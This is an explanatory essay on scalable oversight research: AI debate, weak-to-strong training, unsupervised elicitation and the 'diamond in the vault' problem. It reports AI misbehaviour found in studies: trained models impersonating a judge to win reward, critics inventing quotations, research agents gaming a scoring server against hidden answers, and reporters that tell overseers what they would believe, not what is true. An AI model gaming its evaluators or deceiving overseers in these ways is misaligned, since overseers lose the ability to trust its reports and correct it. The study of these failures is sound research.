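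Debate has an advantage over questioning a single prover. Guan and colleagues point out that the result for debate still holds when the computation includes steps that nobody can inspect, such as human judgements. However, debate requires one of the two models to argue for the correct answer.

Real models don't have unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob had to know the right count for every half, which could take far more work than Alice needed to lie. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, gives protocols in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing to win, even against a far more powerful liar. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation being debated is.

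However, the debater has to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. For a large change to a program, that would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works. The fixed number of judgements can also be very large. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives a version for human judgements that vary by chance. If a parameter for how sensitive the result is to small errors equals 1, the paper's formula requires the judge to repeat a disputed judgement about 20 million times. Numbers in such proofs are often much larger than practice would require, but a number this large means the theorem is still far from a usable procedure.

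### Obfuscated arguments

Sometimes both debaters know that an argument contains a flaw, but neither can find it. For example, a quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime, but if the number is the product of two secret primes, finding either factor may be far beyond both debaters.

Suppose Alice claims that a large composite number is prime. She defends the claim by dividing the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and saying that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of her ten claims is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob has to guess, and Alice divides the range he picks into ten again. They repeat this until one number is left. That number almost certainly won't be a factor, so the judge will rule for Alice.

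This is the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that it came up naturally in earlier experiments, which Barnes described in 2020. It could also affect a three-hundred-page case for a drug's safety, if the critic has good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but can't say which page contains the error.

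Their solution is to let Bob express doubt without naming the flaw:

1. Alice splits her claim into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob gives the probability that each is true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until it is simple enough for a person to judge.
5. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, provided she got the direction right.

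In the example of the large number, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range has a 90% chance of containing none. Alice doesn't know which one it is, so she will probably pick a range without a factor, and Bob will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range in the same way, he will be off by about 1 point in the next round. She therefore earns very little, and Bob wins without finding the factor.

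An honest Alice can lose in the same way if her argument depends on every detail. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most do. Giving each of those studies a 1% chance of being wrong casts at most 4% doubt on her claim, because many would have to be wrong at once. But in a proof with 1,000 steps, a 0.1% doubt about each step could add up to certainty that one is wrong. The protocol can't distinguish a correct argument that depends on every step from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a wrong one, but it makes the method a poor fit for long mathematical proofs, for which Lean is available anyway.

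Bob's work also increases steeply with the number of smaller claims in a round. Going from five claims to ten multiplies his work by more than 30,000, according to the paper's formula. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong, and the July 2026 revision fixes it by changing the definition of a delicate argument.

### Cooperation and selective honesty

These theorems describe what happens when debaters play well, but models first have to learn how. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems in which two competing debaters can't learn the right answers, but two cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments that reveal what the judge accepts, even when those arguments don't help either of them win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a practical method in which models jointly reduce a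 disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can verify. However, models that can cooperate to inform a judge might also cooperate to deceive one.

Other researchers have tried to do without a truthful debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, replaces the two debaters with one untrusted prover. The method applies to results that would stay the same if a few human judgements changed. Guan and colleagues' rewinding method is a version of this that uses fewer resources.

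Debate may have unwanted effects on the judge even when the debaters are truthful and the verdict is correct. In a debate about whether a bridge is safe, for example, one debater could win honestly but take every example of bad construction from the same company. The judge would reach the right verdict on the bridge but come away distrusting the company, even though the debate wasn't about the company.

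Holland and colleagues analyse a mathematical version of this. A debater has to report probabilities, but the judge tolerates small errors, so the debater can nudge its reports up or down without losing. Each nudge conveys a little information about something else, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for reports that keep leaning in one direction, which gives the judge more work. They measure how much information the debate contains but don't test whether people's beliefs change.

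### Sandwiching and the first experiments

To test whether these methods work, researchers need judges who know less than the model and a way to check whether the judges were right. Sandwiching, the set-up in Cotra's example of medical advice, provides both. The model is more capable than the non-experts who use it but less capable than the experts who score the results. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that the measure of success is how close non-expert supervision comes to expert supervision.

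In an early test in 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people chat with an unreliable model about exam questions and long reading passages. People using the model did better than either the model alone or people without it.

In the first debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues, the debaters and the judge were all programs. The judge, an image classifier, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

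Later experiments mostly used questions about a long story that the debaters could read and quote from but the judge couldn't see. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't help human judges. Michael and colleagues (2023) had skilled human debaters hold longer debates, and the judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

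At least some of this success comes from hiding the story from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton also tested weak AI judges on mathematics, code and logic, where they could see the whole problem. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

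### Human judges since 2025

Bowman and colleagues' result has not held up well with better models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people with various kinds of assistance did no better overall than the comparison groups. When a model is very accurate, people have few mistakes to correct and may overrule right answers instead. In the second study, the assistance included AI-written research guidelines, many of which experts considered unhelpful.

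Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each person chose between two statements about obscure scientific or technological developments, read an exchange involving Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

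| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only a little above it. Going by the percentages, about 90 people seem to have judged alone after a debate and 80 after a consultancy. With groups of that size, the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be chance. The gains from voting are more encouraging, but discussing the debate afterwards added nothing. People who were very confident after a debate were right about 75% of the time, so an overseer could act on very confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking.

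Rhetoric can undo some of this. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a persuasive trick, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These tricks shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study was too small to show which tricks worked.

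The researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge and hadn't backfired with any, so the figure may overstate the effect of rhetoric in general. But training would select for effective tricks in much the same way. Both debaters can use such tricks, so the effects might partly cancel out, but the study didn't test debates in which both did.

### AI judges and training by debate

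People can't judge the millions of debates that training might require, so developers would probably use a weaker, trusted AI model for most of them. Such judges have had mixed results. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky and colleagues had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and another say whether it agreed, and then had a weaker model judge the solution. Debate clearly beat consultancy for three of five combinations of models, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the dispute.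 These differences may explain when debate helps, though five combinations are too few to establish a rule. Before relying on a critic, an overseer could measure whether it is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks its objections. A single critique helped almost as much as a full debate and would take less computation.

A critic that has learned to win may behave differently. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. They compared training on the judge's verdicts alone with training in which a critic first criticized each solution. The same model wrote the solutions and the criticisms. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, never to set rewards.

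Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge in nearly all its solutions, and its rewards rose as its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near the peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. Preventing the later decline matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

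In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. A 150-word limit stopped this, but it also prevents critics from properly explaining subtle errors. By the end of training, even critics told to confirm correct solutions rarely did so. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, critics invented quotations from the solution, but letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate.

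Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. Developers can spot a critic that always wins without knowing any answers, but they would have more trouble noticing a judge that slowly becomes less accurate while both sides keep winning about as often as before.

### Wider gaps in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the overseen model pulls ahead. They had models of different strengths play four games, each with one side as overseer, and compared the results with the models' general ratings on a chess-style scale. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten games out of eleven. They then calculated the chance of successful oversight across a gap of 400 points:

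| Game | Overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the traitor in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden trick in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The gap in ability is smaller at each stage than it would be if the first model oversaw the last directly, but every stage has to succeed. If five stages each work 90% of the time, independently of one another, all five will work only 59% of the time. The chance of success falls further as the overseen system gets stronger.

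Debate's lead in the table is partly due to the rules of the games. A judge who tosses a coin will be right in about half of two-sided debates, but a Mafia player who accuses someone at random will usually be wrong. Better evidence for debate is that more capable models were better judges on most of the question sets, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, and the games are much simpler than real oversight. Engels and colleagues also found that stronger models did better at the backdoor game because more of their tampered programs worked, not because they hid the backdoors better.

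### Questions whose answers somebody knows

In all these experiments, the researchers had the correct answers, which they needed to score the judges. Having those answers makes the tests different from the cases debate is meant for.

In many of these debates, the judge lacked only information that a debater could supply. If a story says the butler was in the garden at midnight, a debater can settle where he was by quoting it. A debater can also teach a non-expert a fact from a textbook. For an open question in science, there may be no such passage or fact. The debaters also probably knew many of the answers, as Claude Opus 4.5 presumably did when it argued about supersonic aircraft. Such debates provide little evidence about what happens when neither debater knows the answer, which is when obfuscated arguments are most dangerous.

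Defenders of these experiments can reply that only the difference in ability between judge and model matters to the method. Non-experts are to today's models as experts will be to future ones, so a method that works across many such gaps should also work when experts judge future models. The 2026 studies of AI judges strengthen this reply, because the judges could see the whole problem and were just worse at solving it. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, each training run would also have been the same if nobody had known the answers.

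That addresses the complaint about hidden texts fairly well, but not the one about the debaters' own ignorance. The tasks were also mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, in which a critic can often point to one definite mistake. Kenton and colleagues call the move to tasks without checkable answers the most critical open question.

A better experiment would use claims that nobody can settle today but an external check will settle within a year or so. Models could debate whether each of several hundred drug candidates will work in a certain cell test, before any laboratory has run it. Specialists would record a verdict after a debate, after a consultancy or with no help, and a laboratory would then test every candidate, including those the specialists had rejected. If unaided specialists were right 60% of the time, showing that debate raised this to 70% would take roughly 350 candidates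 for each method. The debaters should be models trained to win, since untrained ones may not have learned to exploit the judge.

Such a test would include questions whose answers neither the judges nor the debaters knew. It would still cover only claims that laboratory experiments can eventually settle, and these may be easier to argue about honestly than a forecast for 2060 or the long-term effects of a policy.

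## Training a model from supervisors who know less than it does

Critique and debate are meant to make a supervisor's judgements more accurate. Other researchers accept that many of those judgements will be wrong, and ask whether a capable model trained on them can still become more accurate than its supervisor.

Suppose a tourist with a phrasebook marks 100 Italian sentences as correct or incorrect and gets 30 wrong. Someone who knows no Italian could learn only the tourist's habits from these marks. An Italian speaker would soon guess that the tourist was trying to judge grammar, and would mark the next 100 sentences much better than the tourist could. A language model trained on a large part of the internet may be in the Italian speaker's position. If it already represents the difference between sound and unsound answers, training only has to teach it to report that difference. Researchers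 call drawing out a model's existing knowledge in this way elicitation.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI by putting a small model in the role of the human supervisor:

1. They trained the small model on questions with recorded correct answers. This weak supervisor then labelled a fresh set of questions, with plenty of mistakes.
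2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels alone.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do with good supervision. Its score is the ceiling.

Weak-to-strong generalization means that the student does better than its supervisor. The researchers measured it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

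If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0, and one that matched the ceiling would score 1.

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as common sense and ethics | Above 0.2 even for very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
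| Chess puzzles | Near 0 for the weakest supervisors, up to about 0.4 when the two models were close in size | Using models of intermediate size as steps |
| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations |

The confidence reward had the largest effect. It lets the student keep its own answer when that answer conflicts with the label. For the weakest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It helps only if the student's own answers are mostly right, since it also strengthens confident mistakes. It made results slightly worse when the supervisor and student were close in size.

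The preference task, the job a reward model does in RLHF, had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably work poorly for models far more capable than people.

### A ceiling that nobody can measure

All three numbers in the formula come from comparing a model's answers with an answer key. Questions that nobody can answer have no key, so nobody can train the ceiling model or find out how accurate it would be. If the ceiling in the example were 95% instead of 80%, the same student would have a PGR of only 0.34.

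An overseer without an answer key can count how often the student disagrees with its supervisor, but can't tell from that count which of them is more accurate. Suppose the supervisor answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the student disagrees with it on 24. If the student is right on 18 of those and the supervisor on 6, the student gets 72 right overall (60 − 6 + 18). If the split is reversed, the student gets only 48 right.

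Researchers can also use the answer key to decide when to stop training. On the language tasks, stopping when the student was most accurate gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, since an overseer who lacks the answers couldn't know when to stop.

### The search for better methods

Theorists have proposed several reasons why a student can outperform its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three from earlier work: the student can represent things that the supervisor can't, its training discourages it from fitting every label exactly, or training stops before it has absorbed the supervisor's mistakes. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) attributes the gains to what the student learned before it saw any labels, which is closer to the example of the Italian. But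 its mathematics assumes that the student has that knowledge, so it doesn't show whether real models have it.

Some recent methods try to discard the supervisor's worst labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activity, whether each label is correct. The student learns only from the labels predicted to be correct. On world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained this way did as well as students trained on the correct answers, and sometimes better. The gains also accumulated when each student became the supervisor of the next. Training the network presumably requires knowing the answers to some questions, but far from all of them.

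In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents searched for better methods. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and the task was again to predict which chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

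One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, gave more weight to labels that agreed with a pattern in the student's internal activity. It then adjusted the student so that it would prefer the same reply regardless of the order in which the two replies appeared.

The methods didn't always work in other settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the second-best had 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude.

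The agents also cheated. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against hidden answers. They worked out the answers to the examples they were least sure of by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose. On the coding task, they ignored the supervisor and ran the programs to see which ones worked. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and disqualified the entries that used them.

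The methods that the agents found can run without an answer key, but the agents needed one to find them, because they improved by watching a score based on known answers. Anyone who uses such a method on questions without known answers has to assume that it works as well there as on the questions used to select it.

### Training on easy problems

An overseer can often label easy questions reliably but can barely label hard ones. Easy-to-hard generalization means a model trained only on the easy questions also does well on the hard ones. To test for it, researchers sort questions by difficulty, train a model on the easy ones, and score it on hard ones whose answers they already know.

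Training models from less knowledgeable supervisors has worked surprisingly well. The summary page *easy to hard generalization* describes research in which training on easy examples matched or beat training on hard ones when the models were tested on hard examples. This held for mathematics, reasoning and knowledge-heavy questions, though not for every way of measuring difficulty. Hard examples are difficult to label correctly, so an overseer with a limited budget may do better to collect accurate labels for easy ones.

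The training and test questions can be very different. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger. A probe is a simple formula that reads a language model's internal activity. They then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. The probe ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

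In these tests, "hard" means hard for a particular model or an average person, because somebody had to know the answers to score them. Assuming that the pattern continues to questions no person can answer is an extrapolation. It seems fairly safe for slightly harder problems of the same type, but much less safe for problems that need ideas not found in any of the easy ones.

### Labels that fit together

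It is also possible to do without human labels altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training examples by looking for a set of labels that fit together. A set gets the score

U = α · (sum of log P(each label, given all the others)) − (number of contradictions)

where P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to a label and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high when the model can guess any label from the rest, which suggests that they all follow one idea. The second rules out simple contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a sum as correct. Without it, the search may give every example the same label, which is very predictable and useless.

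Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, in view of the labels so far.
3. Fix any contradictions this causes.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. Occasionally keep one that lowers it, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
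5. Repeat from step 2, then train the model on the finished labels.

The resulting models were almost as accurate as models trained on the answer key:

| Task | Trained on recorded labels | Trained on labels that fit together |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Telling true claims from common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% |
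| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% |

The recorded labels for the last task were single ratings by ordinary people, and the method beat them. The blog task is the best evidence that the method can exceed human ability, because human judges were right only 60% of the time.

The researchers also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, with no human labels. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

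### When a falsehood fits together better

The score doesn't measure whether labels are true. Until the 1980s, most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. We now know that a bacterium causes many of them. Suppose a model has to label four claims as true or false: that stress causes ulcers, that rest cures them, that antibiotics cure them, and that bacteria can live in the stomach. Under the old theory, the first two are true and the others are false, and these labels don't contradict each other. A model that has read mostly old textbooks might assign 90% probability to each of the old theory's labels given the other three, but only 80% to each of the modern labels. The first term of the score, before multiplying by α, is then 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42 for the old theory and 4 × ln 0.8 = −0.89 for the modern one, so the search favors the old theory.

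*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) helps explain this by treating coherence as a preference for behaviour that is already likely under the pretrained model. Such a preference can remove scattered mistakes, but not a misconception that is more likely under that model than the truth.

Labels can also be consistent with each other while tracking something other than truth. Canavan and colleagues tested several elicitation methods, including one related to the method above that uses less compute, on pairs of solutions to maths problems. When they added a character who agreed with one solution chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation or a change of tense reduced accuracy much less, presumably because these features are less salient to the model. They also tested whether the methods could identify which public political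 statements were factually correct. All but one type of method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

The methods were also overconfident. Given a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, they judged the opinions about as confidently as the maths, although the opinions had no factual answer. Combining many probes or adding some easy labelled questions helped in places, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed until they cause serious harm, because people would use these methods where they have no answers to test against.

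A model also can't learn from consistency what a particular person wants. In a test designed to be impossible, Wen and colleagues (2025) defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

### The diamond in the vault

In these experiments, a model might learn the wrong idea by accident. A more specific worry is that training could teach a model to report what people would believe instead of what is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this worry with an imaginary vault that contains a diamond.

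An AI system operates the doors, alarms and other machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. For each possible sequence of actions, it predicts what the security camera will show, and it carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. But the diamond would also appear safe on video if somebody replaced it with a perfect fake or tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly in such a case, the system must somehow represent what happened, and the problem is to get it to report this.

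An obvious solution is to add a reporter, a part of the model that reads its internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope it generalizes to harder ones.

This training could produce two kinds of reporter. A direct translator finds the diamond in the model's internal picture of the world and reports where it is. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

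| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can't correctly label the case of the perfect fake, so the training data contain only cases like the other two. The two reporters give the same answers in those cases and get the same reward, so more data of the same kind wouldn't separate them. If people make a mistake in the labels, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistake.

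Better data would help somewhat. One person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers and then label what really happened. These cases would expose a reporter that simulated an ordinary observer, but not one that simulated an extremely careful observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics no human understands.

Developers could also reward the reporter for answers that vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is real or fake. *ELK prize results* describes how the reporter could earn this reward without becoming more honest, by using the model's internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations that would fit the video.

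These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal for which they could imagine a plausible failure.

Much depends on which reporter is simpler to learn. Direct translation could be simpler because the model has already computed where the diamond is, and the reporter only has to put that into words. Simulating a person also requires reasoning about what that person would notice. But a language model has been trained extensively to predict what people write, so it may already have most of what a human simulator needs.

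The weak-to-strong experiments are somewhat encouraging because larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. But Burns and colleagues point out that this may not hold for human supervisors. The students in the experiments had no special practice at imitating small models, whereas future models will probably be very good at imitating people.

### Knowledge that a model doesn't use

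All of these methods can draw out only what the model has already learned. In the published tests, the model had usually learned what the task required. Simple science questions like those in the language tasks, for example, probably appeared in some form in the students' original training data. Burns and colleagues therefore also tried an image model that had never seen a labelled picture, with an older and weaker image classifier as its supervisor. The student still did much better than the supervisor, so the model doesn't need to have seen the answers written down.

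Even when a model has the knowledge, drawing it out may be difficult. The 2026 post *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* describes a challenge in which readers who knew no Greek had to get Claude Opus 4.6 to correctly complete a fill-in-the-blank exercise from an Ancient Greek textbook. The model kept getting some accents wrong, because Greek accents change with the surrounding words. When the post's author translated the passage into English and had the model translate it back, all the accents were right.

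More than 20 people sent in attempts, but none got Opus 4.6 to solve the exercise. Most asked the model to check its work or to choose the best of many tries, which seemed to the author to work slightly worse than simply giving it the exercise. The author could get the right answer only by knowing that accents were the problem. About a week after the challenge began, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which solved the exercise at the first attempt once the author had turned on its extended reasoning. The contest was informal and covered only one exercise, but it shows that asking a model to look for mistakes may not bring out everything it has learned.

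Elicitation may not resolve an open conjecture, because the model may not contain the answer. OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours to find their Navier–Stokes proof, and it is hard to believe that the underlying model contained the answer before they started. Elicitation may be more useful for checking whether a finished argument has a gap, since a model that can write such an argument is more likely to be able to detect a bad step than to have contained the conclusion from the start.

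### Mistakes that the student copies

A supervisor's systematic mistakes, which a strong student may be especially good at learning, do more harm than its random ones. With unlimited data, a student that fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly would copy every mistake, and its performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero.

The original experiments showed clear signs of copying. In many cases, a plainly trained student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 60% of questions and the student agrees with it on 76%, the student must repeat the supervisor's mistake on at least 16 questions in every 100. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*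 (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by theory. It recommends avoiding too much training and using an accurate supervisor whose confidence matches how often it is right.

A less accurate supervisor can train a better model. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student model inherits the mistakes that it can represent and may filter out the rest. Suppose one supervisor is right 80% of the time and makes scattered mistakes, while another is right 85% of the time but always accepts answers that cite a famous journal. The student may average out the first supervisor's mistakes but learn the second's habit of trusting the journal.

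Imitation can also make a student lose abilities it already had. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that training a strong model to behave like a weaker one pulls it down towards the weaker model's level. The paper proposes comparing two models, one better at the task than the other, and teaching the student the difference between them. The student then learns what improved the better model without copying that model's overall behaviour.

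Human supervisors make systematic mistakes too, and models learned to exploit those mistakes in the 2024 experiments on misleading answers. A model could also exploit the mistakes of a reward model trained on weak labels. The reward model might judge ordinary answers accurately but misjudge others, which a model trained to score highly would find. Burns and colleagues measured only how well their reward models predicted preferences, and did not test whether they would stay accurate under such training.

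In one case, a reward model built without human labels held up when it was used to train the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant over 250,000 episodes. But the final scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models. If the two shared a blind spot, the assistant could have learned to exploit it and still scored well.

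## Which fields offer a cheap check and which do not

Researchers have mostly tested training from weaker supervisors on questions whose answers somebody knew. Overseers will have to depend on such methods more in some fields than in others. A cryptographer can run a proposed attack and see whether it recovers the key. A government that adopts a model's plan for pensions will wait decades for the result, and people will still disagree about how much of it the plan caused.

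### Five questions about a check

Anyone who wants to know how well people can oversee AI in a field can ask:

1. Can someone state the claim exactly? "This drug halves the growth of these cells" is exact, and "this drug is promising" isn't.
2. What does a check cost in money, equipment and expert time?
3. How long does it take?
4. How easily does a wrong answer pass?
5. What does the check leave out?

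The table answers them for typical claims in eleven fields. The entries are rough judgements.

| Field | Exact claim? | Cost | Time | Can a wrong answer pass? | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Usually | Low once a Lean proof exists, plus expert reading of new definitions | Minutes to days | Very rarely, if the statement is faithful | Whether the theorem matters |
| Algorithms | Yes | As in mathematics | Minutes to days | Very rarely with a proof, more easily with tests | Whether the method is faster on inputs of realistic size |
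| Cryptanalysis | Yes | Computing time | Seconds to weeks | Rarely if the attack runs in full | Attacks that nobody has found |
| Software | Partly | Low for tests, high for careful review | Seconds to weeks | Fairly easily | Missing requirements, security holes |
| Weather forecasting | Yes | Almost nothing | Days | By luck once, but rarely over a whole season | Very unusual storms |
| Biology and materials | Often | Laboratory work | Days to months | Fairly easily | Effects outside the dish, whether a material is new |
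| Medicine | Yes, for a chosen outcome | Very high | Years | Less easily in a large randomised trial | Rare harms, patients unlike those in the trial |
| AI research | Yes for a score, often not for a question | Computing time | Hours to weeks | Fairly easily, through lucky runs | Whether the score measures what matters |
| Alignment research | For known failures | Low on small models | From half an hour | Fairly easily | Unknown failures, future models |
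| Public policy | Rarely | Very high | Years | Easily | What would have happened otherwise, whose interests should count |
| Philosophy | Sometimes | Expert reading | No fixed end | Easily | Whether the premises are true |

The time a check takes matters especially for training. A laboratory can pay to run more tests at once, but a model can't learn from a result until it arrives. A model that gets a result every half hour can improve on its previous attempt about 17,500 times a year, compared with six times in thirty years if each result requires a five-year trial.

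These entries can change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) note the familiar point that AI may speed up drug discovery but not clinical trials, which take years. They think people too often stop there instead of asking whether drug testing itself can be faster, for instance by using computer simulations. A simulation would be much cheaper than a trial but would let more useless drugs through, and researchers could find out how many only by comparing its predictions with real trials.

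### Proving theorems and choosing concepts

Many fields, most clearly mathematics, contain both claims that are easy to check and claims that nobody knows how to check. The software engineer Sean Goedecke divides mathematics into solving puzzles and generating ideas (Goedecke (2026), *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*). As an example of an idea that took no effort to produce, he makes up the "Goedecke set", the natural numbers whose digits add up to a prime, such as 12 and 25. A model could prove a hundred theorems about this set and the proof checker Lean could check them all, but no program can determine whether the set is worth studying.

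Mathematicians find out whether a concept is worth having by using it, which can take decades. If the concept helps solve a problem that many people had failed to solve without it, that is good evidence for it. Famous open problems have therefore been a slow external check on concepts. Goedecke explains that AI could weaken this check by solving the problems "the hard way", without any new concept that people can use. He also thinks it is unclear whether AI models lack new ideas, and dismisses the view that they never could have them.

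In cryptanalysis, a working attack shows that a system is weak, but a long expert review that finds no attack, such as the review of HAWK, doesn't show that the system is strong. In philosophy, a computer can check whether a conclusion follows from premises written in formal logic, but not whether the premises are true. A city can measure within a month whether a new bus timetable has cut the average wait to ten minutes, but no measurement will show whether it should have spent the money on schools instead.

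An overseer therefore has to ask the five questions about each claim, even when all the claims come from one model and one field. For example, a model whose proofs have all been correct may still have poor judgement about which theorems to prove.

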